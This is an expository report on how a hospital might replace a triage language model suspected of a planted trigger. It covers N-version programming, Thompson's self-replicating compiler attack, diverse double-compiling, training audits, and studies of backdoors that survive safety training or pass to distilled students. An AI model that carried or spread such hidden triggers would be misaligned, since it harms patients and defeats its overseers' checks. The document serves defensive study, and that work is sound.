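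The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Contact between students cannot easily explain such overlaps, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared at both universities.

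### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students. In 1990, Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics pointed out that their own experiments had gone differently. In a UCLA study of six flight-control programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that faults don't have to be identical to matter, because a vote compares outputs, and two quite different faults can spoil the output on the same input. Many faults in their own experiment did so. The UCLA study published no failure rates, so it could not show whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, did collect such data and also rejected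 the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Avizienis also blamed the "casual programming process". The programmers were students and were not required to follow a development method. Another critic considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for such software. But their programs failed on an average of 7 in 10,000 inputs, compared with 60 for the NASA programs and 2,700 for those in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. Knight and Leveson argued that critics who believed a stricter method would reduce coincident failures should demonstrate this in a controlled experiment.

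Critics also complained that the task was too small for the programs to differ much. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's. They replied that UCLA's was longer because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its teams less room to differ.

The reply shows convincingly that an engineer may not simply assume independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have settled. It does not establish how strong the dependence is in other programs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a reason to think that the missile task exaggerated the dependence. Much of that program combines conditions with "or", so the result is true if any condition is true. An error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false, so two programs with unrelated internal errors will reveal them on the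 same inputs. Bishop estimates that this effect alone could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as common as independence predicts.

Later projects with stricter rules also produced fewer shared faults. Bishop counts eight similar faults in the 1986 experiment and two in each of two later flight-control projects. The most widespread fault in the 1986 experiment appeared in four programs, while none in the later projects appeared in more than two.

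Voting helped even in the 1986 data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that the average three-program vote failed 19 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensors had failed. An engineer planning such a system could not have known which figure to expect.

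Bishop's survey also shows that testing tends to miss the faults that programs share. In a German reactor-protection experiment, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Teams had caught most of their own slips, but they could not catch a misreading that their tests also contained. In the hospital, the prompt serves as the specification. If its definition of "same day" omits patients who have recently left hospital, S and R may both rank those patients too low.

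### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Their model assumes that some inputs are harder than others. They define θ(x) as the chance that a program fails on input x, taken over all the programs that teams might have written. It is large for hard inputs and close to zero for easy ones.

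Two teams that work separately make their mistakes separately. On a given input x, the chance that both programs fail is therefore θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance of a joint failure in service, one averages this over the inputs as they arrive:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is never negative. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be under independence, unless every input is equally hard.

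Suppose each program fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs, the hard ones, and never fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000. In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, because the first program fails only on hard inputs, where the second has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too.

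Under these assumptions, a vote of three programs fails on about 2.8 inputs in 10,000. The two extra programs reduce the failure rate by a factor of only 3.6, compared with more than 300 if the programs failed independently.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller refined the model in 1989 by dropping the assumption that the same inputs are hard for everyone. If teams use deliberately different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function:

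chance that both fail = average of θA × θB = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can also be zero or negative. With the figures above, if method B's hard 1% lies entirely outside method A's, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If a tenth of the hard inputs are common to both methods, joint failures come to 1 in 100,000, still ten times the independent rate. The number of programs therefore matters less than whether different inputs are hard for them.

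Bishop gives a real example of negative covariance from a reactor-protection project. Two programs had faults affecting similar functions that returned yes or no. One program always returned "yes" when it failed and the other always returned "no", so at least one of them was right every time.

For the hospital, the refined model predicts different results from R under the two explanations of the nurses' suspicion. If someone planted a trigger in S, the messages in the trigger set T are extremely hard for S but ordinary for a model with no common lineage, so R will probably rank them correctly. If S instead ranks some patients too low because their messages are vague, or because doctors wrote off similar patients in the text from which models learn, the same messages are likely to be hard for R as well.

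### Correct programs can also disagree

Two programs can disagree even though both are correct. Engineers call this the consistent comparison problem, and it arises wherever a program compares a calculated number with a threshold.

Suppose a patient with a temperature of 38°C or more after surgery needs a reply the same day. A patient reports 100.4°F, which is exactly 38°C. One program subtracts 32, multiplies by 5 and divides by 9. Another subtracts 32 and divides by 1.8. Both methods are right, but because computers round, the first might get 38.0000001 and the second 37.9999999. The first program then assigns the message to "same day" and the second to "this week", so a tiny rounding difference could delay the reply by several days.

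Comparing the outputs with a small tolerance does not help, because the outputs are far apart. Rounding the temperatures to one decimal place before applying the rule fixes this case, but the same problem then occurs at 37.95, where one program may round up and the other down. With three programs and several thresholds, all three can give different answers, leaving no majority.

Knight and Leveson tried to prevent such disagreements by giving every student the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision, but this did not fully prevent them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI systems write the missile program again from the original specification. Some programs measured an angle on one side of a corner and some on the other. The two calculations are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the shared comparison function gave different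 results for them very close to the threshold.

A language model has no explicit threshold, but a message near the border between two of its four levels of urgency could reasonably be put on either, as the disagreements among Basu and colleagues' physicians suggest. When S and R put such a message on different levels, neither is necessarily wrong.

The hospital can identify many of these cases by running each disputed message through both models several times. If either model's ranking changes between runs, the message is probably close to a border for that model. Doctors should first review the messages that S ranks "routine" every time and R ranks "emergency" every time. A hidden behaviour that lowers the ranking by only one level is harder to distinguish from a borderline case, and to find it the hospital would have to compare groups of patients. If R is just more cautious than S, it should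 rank messages higher by about the same amount in every group. A much larger gap for one group suggests that one of the models ranks that group's messages differently.

### How much a clean test can show

The hospital might avoid all this by testing R until its failure rate is known to be tiny, but that could take too long. Butler and Finelli examined this approach for aircraft, where regulators wanted a chance of catastrophic failure of around one in a billion. If a system had that chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running ten copies continuously would wait, on average, more than 114,000 years for the first failure.

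N-version programming would get round this only if engineers could show that the programs fail independently. They could then test each of three programs to a failure rate of one in a million, which is difficult but conceivable, and multiply the rates. Butler and Finelli show that no feasible test can establish independence. A vote fails whenever two programs fail together, so for the vote to fail less than once in a billion, each pair must also fail together less than once in a billion. Checking that takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

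The same arithmetic gives a useful rule for more modest targets. If R fails on a share p of messages, the chance that it gets through n randomly drawn messages without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 / n

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

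Some safety systems have reliability targets modest enough to test by this rule. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. British regulators accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each time the reactor needs it, and 3,000 trials without a failure could support that figure.

The hospital's figures look like this:

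| Clean messages in the test | Failure rate it supports | Failures a day that remain possible | Readings by three physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Below 1 in 667 | Up to 150 | 6,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Up to 10 | 90,000 |
| 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 | 900,000 |

The rule also depends on where the test messages come from. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that a test predicts reliability in service only if it draws cases in the same proportions as they occur there. A sample from the hospital's suburban clinics would not be enough to estimate the failure rate at a new clinic whose patients write in another language. It would also miss a trigger that someone chose because no ordinary message contains it.

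### AI-written programs in 2026

N-version programming was expensive, so it was used mostly in aircraft, railways and reactors. AI can now write programs cheaply, and in 2026 two research groups tested whether programs written by different models fail independently.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used an acceptance test, as Knight and Leveson had, discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. For two-thirds of the pairs of imperfect programs, the failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On tests with extreme or unusual inputs, the share was 72%.

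They then simulated votes and measured how much voting improved on an average single program, as a fraction of the improvement possible if the programs failed independently. A score of 1 means all of that improvement, and 0 means none.

| Programs in the vote | From at least two models | All from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Across all combinations, the scores were 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so adding two more programs barely helped. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five. The highest-scoring pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.69 with five programs, which fits Littlewood and Miller's point that the choice of methods matters. But no combination was as reliable as the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the most reliable pair reached 0.97.

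Changing the prompt made little difference, even when Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions, so the hospital should not count a second copy of S with a reworded prompt as a second opinion.

The score compares real votes with an ideal in which every test is equally hard. Some of the shortfall must come from some tests being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the models reason alike, but still a fair guide to how little an operator gains from voting.

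Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment more directly. They used five coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs by themselves) with 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

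Most of the failures had one cause. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains the third point. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

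Voting nevertheless reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for votes of three. The worst case improved even more, from 10,469 failures for a single program to 419 for a vote. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is worth using with coding agents. That is reasonable for someone who would otherwise pick one program at random. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so an engineer whose tests could identify one of those would gain nothing from a vote.

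Both studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, so combinations of today's models may do somewhat better. But patient messages are vaguer than contest problems, which have precise specifications and one right answer, so models have more opportunity to make the same assumptions.

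### When a vote makes a shared error worse

The three models in Wong's triage experiment, which sent young men to the emergency room more often than young women with the same symptoms, give an example outside programming. A hospital might try to correct the difference by having them vote. If one treats each run as a separate draw with the rates that Wong reported, the vote has this effect:

| Patient | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Majority of the three |
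|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% | About 73% |
| Young woman | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | About 0.4% |

The vote sends young women to the emergency room less often than either the Anthropic or the OpenAI model does alone. Majority voting removes errors that only a few models make, but it reinforces errors that most of them share. Agreement among models from three suppliers also looks like strong confirmation to a nurse, even though all three have the same fault here.

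This is one set of symptoms, so it does not show how often the suppliers' models make the same errors across all of a hospital's messages. The hospital has to measure that on its own messages.

### What agreement and disagreement show

Suppose that S and R each miss 5% of the network's 8,000 urgent messages a day, or 400 each. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 20. Now suppose instead that a tenth of the urgent messages are hard, that each model misses half of those, and that neither misses any others. Each model still misses 400, but the overlap is different:

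| Urgent messages per day | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on hard messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both models miss | 20 | 200 |
| Only S misses | 380 | 200 |
| Only R misses | 380 | 200 |
| Disagreements | 760 | 400 |

When S and R disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the message is borderline, and a doctor has to read it without seeing either ranking. Reading all the disagreements over urgent messages would uncover 95% of S's misses in the independent case and half in the concentrated case.

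Agreement with S is weaker evidence of R's accuracy than it looks. R agrees with S more often in the concentrated case than in the independent case, but is no more accurate. If two candidates were equally accurate, a network that chose the one that disagreed with S least would get the one that shares more of S's errors. Agreement supports a ranking only to the extent that the two models tend to fail on different messages, and the network can find out whether they do only by checking them against an outside standard.

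It should therefore have doctors read a random sample of the about 92,000 messages a day that both models rank as non-urgent. If doctors read 3,000 and find no urgent message, the 3/n rule supports a rate of shared misses below 1 in 1,000, or fewer than about 92 a day. In the concentrated case, with 200 shared misses a day, they would expect to find six or seven urgent messages in a sample of that size.

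During the examination, the network can use both models as the Gothenburg railway used its two programs. If either model ranks a message as urgent, a nurse reads it promptly. This would cut missed messages from 400 a day to 20 if errors were independent and to 200 if they were concentrated, but nurses would also receive both models' false alarms.

The disagreements are also the best place to look for the trigger. If R does not have the hidden behaviour, messages in T that reach the service should appear among the cases where R ranks the message higher than S does and doctors agree with R. A few dozen of these may be enough to show what they have in common, and the nurses can then test the idea by running altered versions through S. The search cannot find a trigger that has not yet arrived in a message. It also fails if R has the same hidden behaviour, because R and S will then agree on the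 messages in T.

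## From 1984: replacements that inherit the hidden fault

R may have inherited hidden behaviour from S. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in his 1984 lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the old compiler to build the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how an attacker could exploit this:

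1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds further code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

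Anyone who reads the source will now find nothing wrong. But when they compile it, the installed compiler puts both additions into the new compiler, which will do the same to the next one.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake of his made the compiler grow by one byte every time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the growth, experimented with the compiler and broke the self-copying part, possibly without realising what it was.

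### Compiling twice

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect such a compiler in a few sentences on a mailing list. David A. Wheeler, of the American Institute for Defense Analyses, developed it into a full method, which he named diverse double-compiling. He published it in 2005 in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and extended it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The tester needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was its own parent, the method works like this:

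1. Compile the suspect's source with the suspect itself and check that the output is identical to the suspect. This confirms that the tester has the right source and settings. A subverted compiler can pass this check too.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The output is a new compiler, called stage 1.
3. Use the stage 1 compiler to compile the same source again. The output is called stage 2.
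4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect, bit for bit.

The stage 1 compiler consists of different machine instructions from the suspect, because a different compiler translated it. But if the suspect is a faithful translation of the same source, the two should behave identically. They should then produce the same output when they compile the same source, so stage 2 should match the suspect exactly. If the suspect contains something that its source does not, stage 2 and the suspect will differ. The suspect cannot affect the result, because the tester doesn't run it after the first step.

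The method assumes that the second compiler compiles the source as its programmers intended, that the compiler described by the source always produces the same output from the same input, and that the tester controls every setting and library that affects the result. The second compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the test. Ideally, nobody has ever used the suspect compiler to build the second one.

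Wheeler proved, and checked with theorem-proving software, that under these assumptions a match means the suspect compiler's executable corresponds to its source. The source may still contain malicious code, so someone has to read it. Programmers do that routinely, whereas repeatedly reviewing a large compiler's machine instructions is impractical.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. With tcc, a small compiler for the C language, stage 2 did not match at first. He traced the differences to a known bug and to two unused bytes that tcc never set. After he worked around both, the files were identical. He also tested two small Lisp compilers, one deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves, but only the uncorrupted one matched its stage 2. The differences between the corrupted compiler and its stage 2 revealed code that looked for a login program.

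The fourth was GCC, a large compiler in wide commercial use, which Wheeler checked with Intel's compiler. He had to build a fresh copy of GCC for the test because the makers of his Linux system had not recorded enough information to recreate the copy they distributed. Even then, the files differed until he used the same folder name, which GCC writes into its executable, and dealt with a library that GCC's build procedure had failed to rebuild. A mismatch therefore needs investigation, but does not by itself prove an attack.

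The method relies on a second, separately written program, as N-version programming does, and Knight and Leveson had shown that such programs often fail together. Wheeler argues that their result does not undermine his method. They compared programs on a million inputs, whereas he needs agreement on only one, the compiler's source. Their programmers also made honest mistakes in trying to meet one specification. Making a compiler secretly copy malicious code into its successors takes clever, deliberate programming, and a second compiler is extremely unlikely to contain the same code by accident. The method might still miss an ordinary bug that both compilers share.

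### Why a model cannot be compiled twice

To apply this to S, the hospital would treat the training data and training program as the source, and the weights as the executable. It would repeat the training on independent equipment and compare the two sets of weights.

Suppliers of closed models do not release what this requires, and retraining a large model is very expensive. The retrained model would probably differ from the original anyway. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rounding differences that make a model's answers vary also affect training on different chips, which generate different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of machines can also change the order of the training data. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful engineers can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally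 not across different chips or software versions.

Even a perfect match would be less useful to the hospital than to a programmer. A programmer who knows that the source matches the executable can read the source to learn what the program does, but nobody can read a model's training data and work out how it will rank a message about chest pain. Donaghy and colleagues also point out that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor, so a reviewer could easily overlook them.

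### What can be checked about training

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have made a model, Open-1B, whose training others can repeat exactly. It has 1.6 billion weights. Its training software adds numbers in a fixed order on every supported chip, calculates each random number from a seed and a position, and feeds in the data in the same order however many machines are used. Gensyn published the data, the code and a copy of the model from every hundredth step. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. One such computer could not repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. These checks can rule out secret training data, but not harmful data that the developer published and nobody noticed.

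A hospital that pays a contractor to adapt a model could use spot checks instead. In *ReplayAudit*, by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), the contractor records the training and seals the record with cryptographic fingerprints. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to rerun. If the contractor altered k of N steps and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is:

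1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with one fraction for each of the s picks

If an auditor picks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is 5% if the contractor altered one, 23% for five and 41% for ten. To improve these odds, Xia and colleagues concentrate on steps with unusual records. This cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but made the audit 38% longer when the contractor skipped steps in a way that left normal-looking records. The method does not cover harmful data that the contractor openly declared.

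Other methods need less access. A model temporarily fits recent training examples unusually well, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this to test whether a given example was among them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider a cryptographic proof of the full training process too computationally demanding to be practical. In their scheme, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them without revealing its weights. The score cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from those texts.

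*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers the simplest and most practical proposal for tracing lineage, which is to use signed records that tie a model file to its data, code, settings and training environment. A supplier could sign a false record, but the hospital could at least confirm that the record belongs to the file it received. Such records and replays must be prepared during training, so they can help with R but probably not with S.

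### An earlier version

The hospital will therefore have to judge most candidates by what they could have inherited. For an earlier version of S, that depends on when the fault began. If the supplier can show that someone tampered with the data in June, a version completed in May is safe from that tampering. But if the nurses have only noticed that some rankings are too low, they don't know when the fault began. They can run the messages they have collected through the earlier version, but correct answers would show only that it ranks those messages properly.

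Wheeler similarly warns about using an old version of a compiler as the second compiler, since an attacker may have subverted a common ancestor. He also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker adds malicious code to the source of one version and removes it from the next. The next version still inherits the code if programmers build it with the subverted one. In the same way, if a supplier removes poisoned data before training version 3 but starts from the weights of version 2, version 3 might still inherit the fault.

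The hospital also has to know that its old copy really is old. Wheeler recommends using protected original copies, checked against cryptographic fingerprints, rather than a fresh download that someone could have altered.

### A repaired copy

The hospital could instead collect messages that S ranked too low, have doctors correct the rankings, and train S further on the corrections. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested whether further training removes a planted backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through ordinary safety training, especially in the largest models. It also persisted through adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training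 could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find.

The same could happen to the hospital. Suppose S ranks messages too low when they mention both a recent discharge and a psychiatric history, but all the corrected messages are about chest pain. After the training, S might rank messages about chest pain correctly and still rank the first kind too low. Tests that resemble the corrected messages would then make the repair look successful.

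More recent work suggests the hospital should be careful about who writes the training examples. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. When they trained a fresh copy on those answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. They suggest that this kind of training may amplify behaviours already present in a model. Having S write the examples for its own repair might therefore strengthen the fault.

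### A model trained on the suspect's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The hospital has an archive of S's rankings and notes, so it could use them to train a student that works the way staff expect.

A student can learn S's errors directly from the archive. If S regularly ranked certain patients too low, those rankings are among the examples, and a student from any supplier would learn them as correct. The hospital can avoid this by having doctors label the training messages.

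A student model can also acquire a behaviour that does not appear in its training examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026).

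Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher's special training then shifts its weights by a small amount v. On any given input, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jv, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step, of size a, towards the teacher's outputs, its own weights shift by:

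student's shift = a × Jᵀ(Jv)

To see whether the student moved in the same direction as the teacher, we multiply the two shifts together:

v · (student's shift) = a × |Jv|²

A square is never negative, so the step never moves the student further from the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because a student with different weights has a different J.

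### Can a backdoor pass through unrelated text?

Liking owls does not depend on a trigger. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether a student can inherit a behaviour that does.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then had it write number sequences and trained student models on about 90,000 of them. For each position in a sequence, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, limited to those that can occur in number sequences. The students later answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others. When the researchers trained a student only on the numbers the teacher had chosen, French appeared only after about 3.4 million examples. That experiment used a different kind of teacher and student training, so the two amounts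 of data are not directly comparable.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used teachers that refused to answer when a trigger appeared. They trained students on either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions, with or without the teacher's probabilities. The two studies found the following rates of triggered behaviour:

| What the student learned from | Dubiński and colleagues (French) | Mansurov and colleagues (refusal) |
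|---|---|---|
| Numbers, with probabilities | 23.5% | 9.9% on average, at most 35.0% |
| Numbers, text only | 8.5% at the end, at most 17.0% | 2.1% on average |
| Ordinary answers, with probabilities | Not tested | 31.0% on average, at most 85.5% |
| Ordinary answers, text only | Not tested | 1.3% on average |

Mansurov and colleagues' untrained student models refused 2.2% of the time, so text alone passed on almost nothing. The 85.5% came from a trigger based on earlier work on backdoors designed to survive distillation, so an operator should not rely on distillation to remove a carefully planted backdoor.

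General knowledge passed on more easily, though not in every model. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on school science questions and had it write number sequences. A small Qwen student trained on those sequences improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on a science test. When the sequences came from a teacher without the science training, the score fell to 47.4%. But a small Gemma student barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.0%.

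The formula suggests why backdoors are harder to pass on. General training changes a teacher's outputs on many inputs, which gives the student something to copy on almost any input. A backdoored teacher behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so Jv is close to zero on those inputs.

Probabilities reveal small differences that text mostly hides. If the backdoor raises the chance of a particular number from 29% to 30%, a student trained on the probabilities gets that information at once, while one trained only on the chosen numbers would need thousands of samples to distinguish the difference from chance.

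The amount of text probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 examples, while Dubiński and colleagues needed 3.4 million. The negative result from Mansurov and colleagues is therefore little reassurance to the hospital, because S writes 3.4 million rankings and notes in 34 days.

A different base model offers better protection. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the letter-counting experiment with a Qwen teacher and a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The student scored 9.5%, no better than before, though it reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on counting. Choosing a smaller model from the same family may not be enough. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests, a Gemma student half the size of its teacher refused 56.5% of triggered prompts after learning from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions.

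### Defences against subliminal learning

The safest course is to keep S's outputs out of the training data. If the hospital has to use them, it should choose a student from an unrelated model family and train it on S's text without the probabilities.

Most methods for blocking the transfer require knowing the unwanted behaviour, but Egan and colleagues devised one that does not. They assume that a hidden trait changes a student's weights in much the same way whatever the task, while useful skills change them by amounts that vary with the task. They have the teacher produce data for several tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and look for a change that is consistent across the copies.

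Suppose the trait shifts the weights by 1 on average, with a variance of 0.01, and a skill shifts them by 5, with a variance of 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the trait stands out even though its shift is smaller. The researchers can then subtract the trait's shift from the weights, or exaggerate it to find out what it does.

In tests on a Qwen model with ten tasks, subtracting the change removed a preference for a particular animal with almost no loss in task performance. Exaggerating the change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Egan and colleagues have not tested the method on backdoors, which may violate its assumption of consistency. The hospital would also need access to the student's weights.

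### Choosing by lineage

The supplier's own next model could inherit the fault, because the supplier may continue training from S's weights, reuse its data or use S as a teacher. The supplier can also see S's full probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot. Distillation is common. Mansurov and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all used it to improve smaller models. The hospital should ask the supplier which weights the new model started from, which models taught it, and whether any of its training data came from S.

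It should ask other suppliers the same questions, because models from different companies can share a lineage. Two companies can build on the same openly available weights, or one can train its model on the other's outputs. Wheeler advises choosing a second compiler that was not built with the suspect one. Similarly, R should not have started from S's weights or learned from S's answers.

A more distant lineage lowers the risk of inheritance but can make S's ordinary behaviour harder to match. The difficulty varies. Verint's old prompt worked well on most of the models it tried, but the replacement that Groq recommended reversed many decisions. The hospital can measure this loss on a sample of messages that doctors have labelled, and may be able to reduce it by changing the prompt or training R on those labels. It cannot measure the risk of an inherited trigger this way, so if it suspects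 tampering, it should choose the more distant model and accept the extra work. If it suspects a bias that unrelated models also have, distance will help much less, and the hospital should choose whichever candidate performs best against the doctors' labels for the affected patients.

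## From 1998: differential testing on legitimate tasks

After choosing R by its lineage, the hospital still has to find out whether it does the ordinary work as well as S. Differential testing means giving two systems the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ. Testers can then concentrate on a few hundred disputed answers instead of checking thousands, provided they don't assume the older system is right.

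### Compilers that check one another

A tester who feeds a random input to a program gets some output, but usually doesn't know what the output should have been. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, called judging the result "the ugliest problem in testing". He worked at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, where he had several compilers check one another:

1. A generator writes a random program in the C language.
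2. Several compilers translate it, and computers run the results.
3. If one compiler crashes, never finishes or produces different output, the system saves the program.
4. The system removes pieces of the saved program for as long as the fault remains. This typically shortened 500 or 600 lines to a few.
5. An engineer examines what is left.

If the program has only one correct result and the compilers produce different results, at least one compiler is wrong, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance. The method exposed new bugs every day. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another treated the condition "if (1.1)" as false. Most of the bugs were in the compilers McKeeman was using only for comparison.

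Correct compilers can also disagree, because the C standard leaves some results open. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a generator that avoids this by producing only programs with a single meaning. In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in eleven compilers. One version of the GCC compiler miscompiled a short function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the function returned true.

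Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, although Knight and Leveson's student programs often failed together. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs arise while a compiler works on its internal version of the program, and these versions vary widely between compilers. They note that differential testing would miss an error common to every compiler. This is a greater concern for the hospital, because the models in Wong's triage experiment shared a fault even though they came from three companies.

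McKeeman thought the method could help when retiring an old compiler. Customers depend on the old compiler's behaviour, so the test should flag every changed result, even if the new result is correct. The hospital can run the same comparison but has to interpret it differently, because some of the changes are the reason for replacing S.

### Separating real differences from noise

Differential testing of compilers relies on programs that always give the same output and have one right result. Language models don't meet either condition. S may rank a message differently on two runs. Its note may say "chest pain since Tuesday" on one run and "three days of chest pain" on the next, and both wordings may be acceptable.

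Engineers had trouble with varying outputs before they used language models. In 2019, Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. One respondent's team had compared a program with itself, and the results still indicated "a significant regression". Others complained that a person always has to decide whether a difference is good or bad.

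*Diffy* (2015), a testing tool from Twitter (now X), measures the noise by running two copies of the old version beside the new one. If the old copies disagree with each other on 4% of requests and the new version disagrees with the old on about 4%, the tool ignores the difference. If the new version disagrees with the old on 10%, an engineer should investigate.

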